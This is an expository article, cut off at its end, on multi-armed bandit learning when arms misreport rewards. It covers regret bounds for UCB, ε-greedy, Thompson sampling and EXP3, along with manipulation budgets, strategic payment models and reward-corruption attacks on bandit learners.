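# Multi-armed bandits with deceitful arms: how arms that misreport rewards mislead a learner, and which regret guarantees survive

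## Bandit learning, regret, and what an arm can lie about

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses one of the same K options in each of T rounds and sees only the reward from that option. The options are called "arms", after the lever of a slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson and names medical trials as a major early motivation, with each treatment as an arm and each patient as a round. Today the learner is more often a website that decides which headline, advertisement or restaurant to show.

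The classical theory treats arms as passive, like drugs, which cannot exaggerate their own effects. But many arms are people or firms with a stake in the learner's choice, such as sellers on a marketplace or contractors bidding for work. A deceitful arm is an arm whose reported reward or description may differ from the true one. Most papers use the term "strategic arm", which emphasizes the arm's motives and includes arms that report honestly, since honesty may well be an arm's best strategy.

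### A learner with two arms

Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Their mean rewards are μ_1 = 0.5 and μ_2 = 0.3, and the learner knows neither number. The gap of an arm, Δ_i, is the best mean minus the arm's own mean, so arm 2 has a gap of 0.2. Regret is the difference between what the best arm would have earned on average over all T rounds and what the learner's choices earned:

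R(T) = μ(1)·T − (sum over rounds of the mean of the arm chosen),

where μ(1) is the largest mean. Each pull of arm i adds Δ_i to the regret, so expected regret is also the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of pulls. In the example it is 0.2 times the number of times the learner pulls arm 2. A learner that alternates between the arms has a regret of 0.1T.

A greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the best average so far, can get stuck on the worse arm. If it tries each arm once, and arm 1 pays 0 while arm 2 pays 1, then arm 1's average is 0, arm 2's average can never fall to 0, and the learner never goes back to arm 1. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The lecture slides *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* state that, in general, the greedy learner pulls the worse of two such arms at least (1 − μ_1)·μ_2·(T − 1) times on average. Its regret therefore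 grows in proportion to T, and such "linear" regret counts as failure. A low-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

Exploration achieves this with little lost reward. Brunskill (2026) proves in *Lecture 10* of a Stanford course that the upper confidence bound algorithm, described below, has expected regret of at most three times the sum of the gaps plus the sum of 16 ln T / Δ_i over the worse arms. For the two arms above, the bound is 0.6 + 80 ln T. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected regret is at most about 1,106, while a learner stuck on arm 2 would lose 200,000.

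The log T rate has the gap in its denominator, so it becomes useless when two arms are almost equal. But confusing almost equal arms loses little reward. Slivkins balances the two effects by splitting the arms at some gap ε. Arms with smaller gaps add at most εT to the regret in total, arms with larger gaps add at most on the order of (K/ε) ln T, and the best choice of ε gives a regret of order √(KT ln T) whatever the means are. Neither rate can be improved much. For every algorithm there is some set of arms on which it loses on the order of √(KT), and no algorithm can beat logarithmic growth on all sets of arms. These limits exist because telling a coin with mean (1 + ε)/2 from a fair coin with 99% reliability takes more than 1/(4ε²) flips, and a learner has to pull the wrong arm to get those flips.

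### How the standard algorithms choose

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, adds to each arm's average a bonus that is large when the learner has seen little of that arm, and plays the arm with the largest sum. In Slivkins's version the index is

UCB_i(t) = μ̂_i(t) + √(2 ln T / n_i(t)),

where μ̂_i(t) is the average reward from arm i so far and n_i(t) is the number of times the learner has pulled it. Take T = 10,000. An arm that has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls has an index of 0.93, while an arm that has averaged 0.3 over 25 pulls has an index of 1.16, so UCB gives the apparently worse arm another try. As the pulls add up the bonus shrinks, and a bad arm drops out of contention.

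ε-greedy needs no index. In the plain form that lecture notes from UMass describe, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. Explore-then-commit does all its exploring at the start: it pulls every arm N times and then plays the arm with the best average for the rest of the game. Neither rule adapts its exploration to what it has seen, and Slivkins's bound for both is of order T^(2/3), up to factors in K and log T, with a suitable N and a suitably shrinking ε.

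Successive elimination is an adaptive algorithm that pulls all surviving arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average plus its bonus falls below another arm's average minus that other arm's bonus. It matches UCB's regret rates. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. In each round it draws one value per arm from these distributions and plays the arm with the highest draw, so it pulls each arm about as often as that arm is likely to be the best.

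EXP3 does not assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution, so it works even when an adversary chooses them. It picks arms at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each arm's estimated total reward. The learner sees only the chosen arm's reward in each round, so EXP3 divides that reward by the probability of picking the arm, which makes the estimates correct on average. With K arms and T rounds, its regret against the best single arm in hindsight is of order √(KT log K).

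The rules differ in how they explore, but all of them use pull counts and rewards. The learner knows how many times it has pulled each arm, but it may have only the arms' reports of the rewards.

### Why unlimited lying defeats every learner

Now suppose arm 2 can report any reward, without penalty or limit. We compare two worlds in which arm 1 is honest and has a mean reward of 0.5.

| | True mean of arm 2 | Reported mean of arm 2 | Best arm | Loss per pull of the other arm |
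|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.3 | 0.7 | arm 1 | 0.2 |
| World B | 0.7 | 0.7 | arm 2 | 0.2 |

In world A, arm 2 lies simply by ignoring its actual reward and reporting 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. An honest arm 2 in world B generates reports with the same distribution.

For any algorithm, randomized or not, let n_1 and n_2 be the expected numbers of pulls of the two arms, so that n_1 + n_2 = T. The algorithm's choices depend only on its own coin flips and the reports. The reports have the same distribution in both worlds, so n_1 and n_2 are also the same in both. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. The worse arm is arm 2 in world A and arm 1 in world B, so the regret is 0.2·n_2 in world A and 0.2·n_1 in world B. These sum to 0.2T, so the regret is at least 0.1T in at least one of the worlds.

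UCB does very well in world B but loses nearly 0.2T in world A. A learner that never pulls arm 2 does very well in world A but loses about 0.2T in world B. Choosing an arm by coin toss every round loses exactly 0.1T in each world, and no algorithm has a better worst case.

The worst-case regret grows with the number of arms. Suppose there are K possible worlds, and in all of them every arm reports a reward of 1 every time. In world j, only arm j actually produces 1, and the rest produce 0. The learner's regret in world j is therefore T minus its expected pulls of arm j. Because the reports are the same in every world, the learner behaves the same way in each, and its regrets across the K worlds sum to (K − 1)T. In at least one world, then, it loses at least (1 − 1/K)T. With ten arms, that is nine tenths of the available reward.

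All of this depends on the learner seeing only reported rewards, while regret is calculated from the true ones. The ordinary lower bounds for bandits also use worlds that are hard to tell apart, but there every pull adds some evidence, and enough pulls reveal which world the learner is in. Here, no number of pulls adds any evidence. Switching to an algorithm built for adversaries doesn't help either. EXP3's guarantee covers any sequence of rewards, but it applies only to the rewards the learner sees. In world A, the learner's reported reward roughly matches arm 2's 0.7 per round, while its true reward is about 0.3.

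### What an arm alters and what it wants

Any positive result about deceitful arms must therefore assume that the arm has less freedom than in world A. Researchers have restricted that freedom in quite different ways, partly because they had different kinds of arms in mind.

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) has the model closest to world A. Each arm adds to its reward signal, and the learner sees only the sum, but regret counts only the true part. The arms are like restaurants on a review site that offer discounts or free dishes to get better ratings and so more recommendations.

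In other models the arm alters a payment. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) uses contractors and investment managers as examples. The pulled arm privately receives a reward v, pays the learner x, and keeps v − x. The payment is itself the report, so the learner knows exactly what it has earned but not how much the arm withheld. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) adds the restriction that an arm can never pay more than it produced in that round. Its example is online sales, where a firm can conceal a sale that followed a click but cannot invent one.

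*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies workers on online labour platforms, who can perform below their natural standard to save effort or above it with extra effort. Better results in this model reflect real improvement, whereas in the model of Feng and colleagues they are faked.

An arm can also misstate something before the learner ever pulls it. In an auction, it can misstate its bid, which is what an advertiser says a click is worth or what a supplier says a job will cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) applies this setting to providers of large language models who compete for users' tasks. The providers do not know in advance what a task will cost them and have to learn it, so a bid can be wrong without being a lie. An arm can instead misstate its description, as when a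 seller doctors a product's attributes to make it look relevant to more searches. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*.

An arm's objective determines the direction of its lie. An arm that only tries to maximize its pulls gains by looking better than it is. If it instead tries to maximize the reward it keeps, world A's strategy hurts it, because it loses 0.4 on every pull by passing on 0.7 while producing 0.3. It does better by passing on too little, so the risk for the learner is that the arm looks worse than it is. The workers in Esmaeili and colleagues' model fall in between, since their utility is the number of pulls minus the effort spent.

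| Model | What the arm wants | What limits it | What it observes | Benchmark for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | pulls | a budget for alterations | its own history | best mean, μ(1) |
| Braverman and colleagues | kept reward | self-interest | all pulls, with or without the payments | second-best mean, μ(2) |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | kept reward and a bonus | self-interest; no paying beyond what it produced | all pulls | second-best mean, μ(2) |
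| Esmaeili and colleagues | pulls at little effort | self-interest; at least one honest rival | its own history, without the round number | best attainable performance; failing that, the best honest arm |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | pulls | self-interest; true rewards seen after each pull | anything | best arm in each round |

### How each limit breaks the two-world argument

If the arm has a limited manipulation budget, its reports in the two worlds eventually differ. In world A, arm 2 must inflate its reports by an average of 0.4 per pull, so a budget of B = 100 lasts about 250 pulls. After that, its reports average the true 0.3, and the learner's average for arm 2 starts to fall. The damage depends on the size of B relative to T.

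If an arm can falsify its description but the learner sees the true reward after each pull, the learner can use those rewards to tell a deceitful arm from an honest one. An arm 2 that promised 0.7 and delivers 0.3 produces a record that an honest arm would not. The learner still has to allow for bad luck before concluding that the arm lied, and a misstatement smaller than the noise is harder to detect.

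Suppose the learner can also pay now and then to measure what arm 2 really produced. By a standard concentration inequality, 60 such measurements are enough to tell a mean of 0.3 from a mean of 0.7 with less than a 1% chance of error, however many false reports arrive in between. The value of these checks then depends on how much each one costs and whether the arm can influence its outcome.

Relying on the arms' self-interest doesn't help the learner detect lies. If arm 2 played world A's strategy, the reports would still match world B's. Instead, the learner announces rules for pulls and payments that make this strategy a poor one for the arm, so the misleading data never arise. This requires that the arm lose something it values by lying. If an arm wants only pulls, loses nothing by lying, and faces no check or later observation, no rules can help, because an arm with mean 0.3 can get as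 many pulls as an honest arm with mean 0.7 by imitating it. The arms must also understand the rules and follow their own interest. Esmaeili and colleagues doubt that individual workers, as opposed to firms, will do so, and ask for a guarantee that holds when arms behave irrationally.

That guarantee comes from honest rivals. An honest arm isn't enough by itself, since the learner loses even though arm 1 is honest in both worlds. It helps when the learner receives what the arms report, such as work or money. If arm 2 reports 0.7, it has then delivered 0.7 and harmed nobody. The arms could still all deliver little together, but one arm that always delivers at least its natural output sets a minimum that a learning algorithm can find.

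### What arms observe

How well arms can coordinate depends on what they observe. Braverman and colleagues distinguish explicit observation, where every arm sees which arm the learner pulled and how much that arm handed over, from tacit observation, where the arms see only which one was pulled. Collusion is generally easier under explicit observation, because the other arms can detect one that undercuts an agreement from the amount it hands over. Even under tacit observation, an arm can notice that a rival is getting more than its share of pulls.

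Esmaeili and colleagues introduce blind observation, in which an arm sees only its own pulls, rewards and effort, and does not know which round it is. Their examples are platforms such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do not see whom the platform picks. In the model of Feng and colleagues, arms also act only on their own history. Kleine Buening and colleagues make no assumption about what arms observe, so their guarantees hold whatever the arms observe. This is the safest choice for a learner who cannot be sure what the arms know, and it matters most where arms can talk to each other outside the game, which blind observation assumes they cannot do.

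### Why the benchmark changes

The natural benchmark for regret is μ(1)·T, the expected total reward from always playing the best arm. This benchmark suits arms whose goal is to be pulled. Ben Yahmed and colleagues explain that such an arm is willing to report all the reward it produces as long as the learner picks it, so the learner can collect the best arm's full value.

An arm that keeps what it does not pass on will not give the learner that much. In the earlier example, with honest means of 0.5 and 0.3, arm 1 needs to pass on only a little more than 0.3 per round to be the better choice, since arm 2 cannot match that, and it can keep almost 0.2. Competition between the arms raises the amount passed on to the second-best mean and no further, which is why regret in these models is measured against μ(2)·T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also count any bonus the learner pays the arms toward its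 regret.

Measuring regret on the payments themselves would be misleading here. If every arm hands over nothing, the best single arm in hindsight also paid nothing, so a learner that receives nothing has zero regret. Some researchers drop regret altogether. In *MESHA* (2026), for example, the learner's task is to identify the best arm with high probability, whatever it earns along the way.

Regret bounds from different models are therefore not directly comparable. If the arms have means of 0.9 and 0.1, a learner with zero regret against μ(2) earns 0.1 per round, while a learner with regret of 0.5T against μ(1) earns 0.4.

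## Arms that inflate their rewards on a limited budget

A restaurant that gives away desserts to improve its ratings can afford only so many. Feng and colleagues include this limit in their model of arms that add to their own rewards to win pulls. The additions may vary from pull to pull and may be negative, but their absolute values can total at most B_i, the arm's manipulation budget, and the arm gains nothing from budget it leaves unspent.

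The learner doesn't know the arms' budgets, but it does know a number σ for which the true rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian. Roughly, this means that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Regret is measured with the true rewards and leaves out the amounts the arms add. Counting those amounts would change the regret by at most the sum of the budgets, which is at most of the same order as the bounds below.

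The best arm has no budget in this analysis, because inflating its rewards would only get it pulled more often and so reduce the regret. B is the sum of the other arms' budgets.

### How many pulls a budget buys

Suppose the best arm has a mean of 10, and a weaker arm has a mean of 8 and a budget of 100. The weaker arm adds all 100 to its first reward. After n pulls its reported average is about 8 + 100/n, which is 108 after one pull, 18 after ten and 10 after fifty. The weaker arm therefore looks better than the best arm until about the fiftieth pull. Each of those fifty pulls gives the learner 2 less on average than the best arm would, so the lie adds about 100 to the learner's regret.

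In general, adding B_i to a single reward raises the arm's average after n pulls by B_i/n, which falls below the gap Δ_i at about n = B_i/Δ_i. Each pull until then loses Δ_i, so the total loss is about B_i, whatever the gap. An arm with a mean of 5 and the same budget of 100 can look best for only 20 pulls, but each of them loses 5.

An arm must use about Δ_i of its budget for each extra pull. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives this rate for a version of UCB. An arm gets on the order of log T pulls through ordinary exploration, and the budget it needs to get well beyond that grows in proportion to the number of extra pulls. The arm with a mean of 8 would need a budget of nearly 10,000 to get 5,000 pulls.

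Fixing the budget in advance can make the model too optimistic, because a real seller earns money from each sale. If each pull brought in enough revenue to inflate the next reward by more than Δ_i, the arm would never run out of budget. Its total budget B would then grow in proportion to T, and a regret of order B would be linear in T.

### The guarantee for UCB

Feng and colleagues use a version of UCB with an exploration bonus of 3σ√(ln T / n_i), where n_i is the number of pulls of arm i so far. They make no change to the algorithm to guard against lies. Its expected regret is at most

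Σ over weaker arms of [ max{3B_i, 81σ² ln T / Δ_i} + 1 + 3Δ_i ].

The bound contains the larger of the two terms, not their sum, because the learner's ordinary exploration also dilutes the effect of the inflated rewards. A budget below 27σ² ln T / Δ_i therefore leaves the bound unchanged. The guarantee holds whatever strategies the arms use, even if one coordinator controls all the weaker arms.

The proof counts how often the learner can pull a weaker arm i. Suppose it has already done so at least max{3B_i/Δ_i, 81σ² ln T / Δ_i²} times. Two things are then small:

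- The lie adds at most Δ_i/3 to the reported average, since the arm has spent at most B_i over at least 3B_i/Δ_i pulls.
- The exploration bonus is also at most Δ_i/3.

Together they cover only two thirds of the gap. Arm i can still have the highest index only if its true rewards have averaged at least Δ_i/3 above their mean, or if the best arm's index is below its own mean. For any given numbers of pulls, each of these events has probability at most T^(−9/2). Summing over all rounds and all possible numbers of pulls adds at most two expected pulls. Including the first pull, which every arm gets, the expected number of pulls is at most the threshold plus 3. Multiplying this by Δ_i bounds the regret from arm i.

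For three arms with means 5, 8 and 10, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the table shows how much each of the two weaker arms adds to the bound when their budgets are equal.

| Weaker arm | Gap | Budget 0 | Budget 10 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5 | 5 | 165 | 165 | 316 |
| Mean 8 | 2 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Total | | 545 | 545 | 696 |

A budget of 10 makes no difference. A budget of 100 matters only for the weakest arm, whose threshold is about 50; the arm with a mean of 8 has a threshold of about 124. Even the bound of 696 is less than 1% of the best arm's expected total reward of 100,000.

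### ε-greedy and Thompson sampling

The dilution argument doesn't depend on UCB's bonus, and Feng and colleagues obtain similar bounds for two algorithms that choose at random.

| Algorithm | Bound for each weaker arm | Arm's best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | max{3B_i, 81σ² ln T / Δ_i} + 1 + 3Δ_i | spend everything at the first pull |
| ε-greedy | 3B_i + O(ln T / Δ_i) | unknown |
| Thompson sampling | max{6B_i, 72σ² ln T / Δ_i} + O(ln T / Δ_i) | unknown |

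The ε-greedy learner explores in round t with probability min{1, cK/t}. Once it has pulled arm i more than 3B_i/Δ_i times, the inflation again raises that arm's average reward by at most a third of the gap Δ_i, and random exploration provides enough samples of arm i and the best arm to detect the remaining difference. Unlike UCB, ε-greedy requires the learner to know the smallest gap, or a lower bound on it, to set the constant c correctly.

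The Thompson sampling learner uses a normal distribution for each arm, centred on the arm's reported average, with variance 1/n_i. Inflating the rewards shifts the centre by the budget spent so far divided by n_i. The budget term is 6B_i because the proof allows this shift to be at most a sixth of the gap, with another sixth allowed for random error in the average of the true rewards. The constant is 144 in the appendix and 72 in the theorem, but the O(ln T / Δ_i) term absorbs the difference.

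If the gaps are treated as constants, all three regrets are thus of order max{B, K ln T} and grow more slowly than T whenever B does.

### Why an arm should spend everything at once

Feng and colleagues prove that an arm facing UCB can do no better than to spend its whole budget at its first pull, which they call "lump sum investing". This strategy is dominant, meaning that for every number n, it gives the arm at least as high a chance of getting n or more pulls as any other strategy would, whatever the other arms do. Spending early gives the arm a high index and a run of pulls. Waiting until its rivals have lost their advantage never helps, even though each early pull shrinks the arm's exploration bonus and dilutes the effect of the inflation on its average reward while the rivals' bonuses stay large.

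The proof uses coupling, which compares two copies of the game. Each arm's nth pull produces the same true reward in both copies, and every arm except arm i follows the same strategy in both. Arm i invests a lump sum in copy 1 and follows a different strategy in copy 2.

The learner pulls the arms other than i in the same order in both copies, although it may have got further through that order in one of them. Whenever it passes over arm i, it pulls the arm with the highest index among the rest. An arm's index changes only when the learner pulls that arm, so this choice depends only on how many pulls of the other arms it has already made.

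Suppose arm i has been pulled equally often in both copies. Every other arm is then in the same state in both. Arm i has the same true rewards and the same bonus in both, but it has used its full budget to raise its average in copy 1 and at most that much in copy 2. So if the learner pulls arm i in the next round of copy 2, it also does so in copy 1. Since the pull counts start equal, and arm i's count in copy 1 could fall below its count in copy 2 only after a round where the two were equal, it never does.

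The proof that the lump-sum strategy is dominant uses two details of the model. The bonus in UCB contains ln T rather than the logarithm of the current round, so an arm's index doesn't change between its pulls. Arms also see only their own history, so rivals can't react to a lump sum. The regret bound for UCB needs neither condition.

Under UCB, lump-sum investing is a dominant strategy for every arm, so all arms doing it is an equilibrium, and it remains one after any history. Feng and colleagues could not determine the equilibria for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which they attribute to the extra randomness in the learner's choices. An arm facing these algorithms may have a better strategy than a lump sum. The upper bounds on regret would still hold, since they cover every strategy, but regret in equilibrium could be lower than they suggest. The July 2026 review of strategic bandits in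 *MESHA* lists no later result on these equilibria.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Lump-sum investing also shows that the bounds are of the right order. Until the learner has pulled a weaker arm B_i/(2Δ_i) times, a lump of B_i adds at least 2Δ_i to its average, enough to put it Δ_i above the best arm. By then the best arm has had enough pulls for its own bonus to be small, so it can't win the round. This argument gives Feng and colleagues a lower bound on the expected regret,

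Δ_min · Σ B_i/(2Δ_i) − O(ln T / Δ_min),

where Δ_min is the smallest gap and the sum runs over the weaker arms. It applies to UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling and holds for any sub-Gaussian reward distributions.

With one weaker arm and a large budget, the lower bound is about B/2 and the upper bound for UCB is about 3B, six times as large. The difference is greater when the gaps are unequal, because the lower bound treats every wasted pull as if it lost only the smallest gap. The lower bound can also be negative for moderate budgets. In the example with means 5, 8 and 10, two budgets of 100 make its first term 70, but the logarithmic term subtracted in the UCB proof is about 166. The bound becomes positive only when each budget exceeds about 240.

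No low-regret algorithm can avoid a loss of order B when the budget is small relative to T, as the argument with two indistinguishable worlds shows. Take the same means as before, but without noise. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5, and in world A arm 2 can report 0.7 instead of its true 0.3 for 2.5B pulls before its budget runs out. Until then it looks just like the honest arm 2 of world B. A learner that pulls it that often loses 0.2 × 2.5B = B/2 in world A. A learner that gives up on arm 2 sooner does the same in world B, where it loses at least a tenth of T if T is at least 5B. Every low-regret algorithm therefore loses about B/2 in world A. With several such arms, the learner has to test each one in the same way, so the loss grows with the sum of their budgets.

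### Ratings with a maximum

Some rewards have a maximum, such as a restaurant's rating on a five-star scale. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an arm can instead raise each reward to 1 until its budget is gone. Feng and colleagues state that this is again a dominant strategy against UCB. An arm with a mean of 0.8 uses 0.2 of its budget per pull on average, so a budget of 100 lasts for about 500 pulls.

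The upper bounds carry over with σ = 1/2, since any distribution on [0, 1] is 1/2-sub-Gaussian. For the lower bound, Feng and colleagues show that the regret is at most O(Δ_min ln T / (1 − μ(1))²) smaller than under lump sums. While the weaker arms raise their rewards to 1, the best arm looks worse than they do by 1 − μ(1), so the learner pulls it only about ln T / (1 − μ(1))² times. The factor 1 / (1 − μ(1))² is only 16 when the best mean is 0.75, but it is 10,000 when the best mean is 0.99, and the lower bound is then useless unless the budgets are huge.

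### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with mean rewards of 5, 8 and 10. The rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. The two weaker arms each had a budget of 0, 10 or 100 and always spent it as a lump sum.

The regret curves have the shape the theory predicts. With budgets of 0 and 10, regret grew roughly with the logarithm of time. With budgets of 100, it first rose steeply, then levelled off once the inflation had little effect on the arms' average rewards. In a second set of runs, regret rose about linearly with the total budget, both when the weaker arms shared it equally and when the weakest arm had all of it. Giving the best arm its own budget made little difference, because the learner pulls that arm so often that its one-time inflation soon has little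 effect on its average. Further runs with rewards between 0 and 1, and means of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, gave similar results.

Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the three algorithms, although the budget term in its proved regret bound is twice as large as in the others'. This ranking is tentative because all arms used lump sums, which are known to be the best strategy only against UCB. A strategy designed for Thompson sampling might hurt it more. The ε-greedy learner also explored less than its theorem requires, with probability 4/t instead of at least 60/t for three arms.

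### If someone can lower the best arm's rewards

The results so far assume that nobody lowers the best arm's rewards. This assumption is reasonable if each arm controls only its own rewards and wants to be pulled. It fails if a restaurant can post bad reviews of a competitor, or if arms keep any reward they do not pass on to the learner.

If someone uses a budget of 100 to lower the best arm's first reward in the earlier example with means 8 and 10, that arm's reported average becomes about −90, and its bonus after one pull is about 9. UCB never pulls it again and loses almost 20,000 over 10,000 rounds. When the weaker arm used the same budget to inflate its own reward, the learner lost only about 100. The difference arises because UCB keeps pulling an inflated arm, which reveals its true rewards, but stops pulling a deflated one, so its average is never corrected. Better algorithms can limit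 this loss, but Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that every algorithm can suffer regret of order KC against an attacker who can alter any arm by a total of C.

Inflating the best arm's rewards, by contrast, does no harm. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where this happens. A platform such as Amazon offers customers discounts to try products that don't yet have the highest rating. Customers who receive a discount tend to give higher ratings, which can inflate the rating of any product, including the best one.

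Here the total inflation has no fixed limit, but the learner's algorithm keeps it small. Under UCB, the platform pays the difference between the top average and the average of the product it wants tried. This difference is at most the product's exploration bonus, √(2 ln t / n_i), because otherwise UCB would not have chosen the product. Liu and colleagues assume that a payment of x raises the rating by at most l·x for a constant l. After n_i pulls, the average inflation is at most 2l√(2 ln t / n_i), so it shrinks at the same rate as the bonus. The regret is at most the sum of 8(l + 1)² ln T / Δ_i over the weaker products, plus a constant. If customers raise their ratings by as much as they receive, so that l = 1, the main term is four times what it would be with unbiased ratings. The total payments are also of order log T. Liu and colleagues prove logarithmic bounds for ε-greedy and Thompson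 sampling as well.

A limit on altered rewards also does not stop an arm from gaining pulls while leaving its rewards unaltered. *MESHA*'s review describes arms that copy themselves, such as a seller who lists one product several times. UCB explores each copy separately, which gives the arm extra pulls. The review names two algorithms, PI-ETC and H-UCB, that are robust to this.

### Choosing several arms at once

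A crowdsourcing platform often gives the same task to several workers. This can be modeled as a combinatorial bandit, where the learner picks a set of arms in each round and sees a separate report from each arm. Finding the best set can be hard even when all the means are known, so the learner uses a routine that finds a nearly optimal set with some probability. The learner's regret is measured against what such a routine could achieve.

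Dong and colleagues add manipulation budgets to this problem. Their algorithm, SCUCB, gives each arm the index

reported average + √(3 ln t / (2n_i)) + B_max / n_i,

where B_max is the largest budget of any arm, which the learner must know. With m arms, the regret is at most

m·D·[ (8·B_max·g + 6 ln T) / g² + π²/3 + 1 ].

D is the largest loss from choosing a bad set, and g measures how accurately the learner must know the individual means to tell good sets from bad ones. If g and D are constants, the regret is of order m ln T + m·B_max. This can be much worse than a bound that depends on the sum of the budgets. For example, if one of 100 arms has a budget of 1,000 and the rest have none, the sum is 1,000 but m·B_max is 100,000.

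Feng and colleagues' learner needs to know nothing about the arms' budgets, and their bound holds for budgets of any size. Dong and colleagues wrongly state that this learner knows how much budget each arm has spent so far, and they present knowledge of B_max as a weaker requirement. Feng and colleagues do write the spent budget as a separate term in the index, but that term is only the part of the reported average that comes from the lie, and the learner sees the sum. Dong and colleagues also wrongly describe the earlier guarantee as limited to constant budgets.

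It isn't clear that SCUCB needs the extra term either. Arms in this model can only raise their rewards, so an ordinary UCB index already lies above the true mean with high probability. The term did help in experiments, perhaps because it favours arms with few pulls over arms that have attracted many by lying. In synthetic tests with 20 arms, two chosen per round and 5,000 rounds, SCUCB had a regret of 302 when the largest budget was 70, compared with 435 for the ordinary combinatorial UCB. When the largest budget was 130, the regrets were 505 and 550. The researchers had tuned the exploration bonuses for both algorithms.

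Dong and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than B_max. The two-world argument above confirms this for a learner that picks one arm at a time.

Dong and colleagues' other experiments cast doubt on the good results for Thompson sampling. In one test, a platform chose two of 284 crowdsourcing workers per task to judge whether a review was about a book. A combinatorial version of Thompson sampling had a regret of 39,607, compared with 27,377 for SCUCB and less than 28,000 for both ordinary combinatorial UCB and EXP3. Dong and colleagues suggest that manipulation easily distorts Thompson sampling's estimates of the reward distributions. However, the workers in this test did not invest lump sums. Each answered honestly with a fixed probability, drawn at random for that worker. In another test, on choosing people to spread a message through a social network, Thompson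 sampling came second to SCUCB, ahead of ordinary combinatorial UCB.

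## An adversary who can alter every arm's rewards

In online advertising, a company can gain clicks by making a competitor's advertisement look unpopular. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that run searches to bring up the competitor's advertisement without clicking on it. The platform's learner then shows the advertisement less often, so it has few chances to learn that people like it.

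The adversary in this model can raise or lower any arm's rewards. It may be a rival arm or an outsider. The corruption level C is the total amount by which it alters rewards over the game, and the learner usually doesn't know C.

### How cheaply an adversary can mislead a learner

Take two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 0 or 1, and suppose an adversary turns every reward from arm 1 into 0. UCB keeps pulling arm 1 until the bonus √(2 ln T / n_1) falls to about 0.3, which takes about 205 pulls when T = 10,000. Half of those rewards would have been 0 anyway, so the adversary's alterations total about 100. With a million rounds, it takes about 307 pulls and alterations of about 150. UCB then stops pulling arm 1 and loses almost 200,000 in reward. Inflating arm 2's rewards by the same total, C, would add only order C to the loss.

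Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who wants the learner to pull one target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker can do this by lowering every better arm to just below the target whenever the learner pulls it. A learner with logarithmic regret then pulls those arms only about log T times in T rounds, and the attacker changes each of those rewards by roughly the difference between that arm's mean and the target's. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a total change proportional to T, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round. Jun and colleagues prove that an attacker who doesn't know the means can still succeed against UCB and ε-greedy with a total change of order log T.

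Against UCB, Jun and colleagues reduce the total alteration even further, to order Kσ√(log T) for an attacker who knows T, where σ again measures the noise in the rewards. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, gives an attack that achieves nearly the same rate without knowledge of T, and proves that with two arms every successful attack needs a total alteration of at least order Δ + σ√(log T). The square root comes from UCB's bonus after a single pull, which the attacker has to outweigh. In the earlier example with means of 10 and 8, the attacker must lower the best arm's first reward by about 11 if T is 10,000, and by about 16 if T is a billion, plus a margin for noise. An alteration this large is possible only if rewards have no lower limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total grows like log T, as in the example with arms of 0.5 and 0.3.

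Misleading an ε-greedy learner takes larger total changes to the rewards. The learner keeps pulling the best arm at random, about log T times in all, and the attacker has to lower the reward each time. Zuo proves that the total change is therefore at least of order Δ log T.

The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that adapts to the rewards it observes. Its total change to the rewards is at most order K log T larger than that of an attack based on the true means.

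Algorithms built for adversarial rewards are also vulnerable, but the attacker must alter the rewards more. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) consider attacks meant to work on any algorithm with regret of order T^α. They prove a lower bound on the total falsification such an attack needs, using a version of EXP3 whose learning rate, the weight it gives to each new observation, is proportional to T^(−α). Because each observation moves this learner so little, the attacker must feed it false losses totalling about T^α, which is order √T for the usual regret rate of √T.

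Wang and colleagues state that if an algorithm has regret R without an attack, then an attacker who sees each pull can force linear regret with alterations of order R. Misleading an algorithm that learns faster takes less alteration, because the algorithm pulls the arms it has rejected less often.

### Acting before or after the learner's choice

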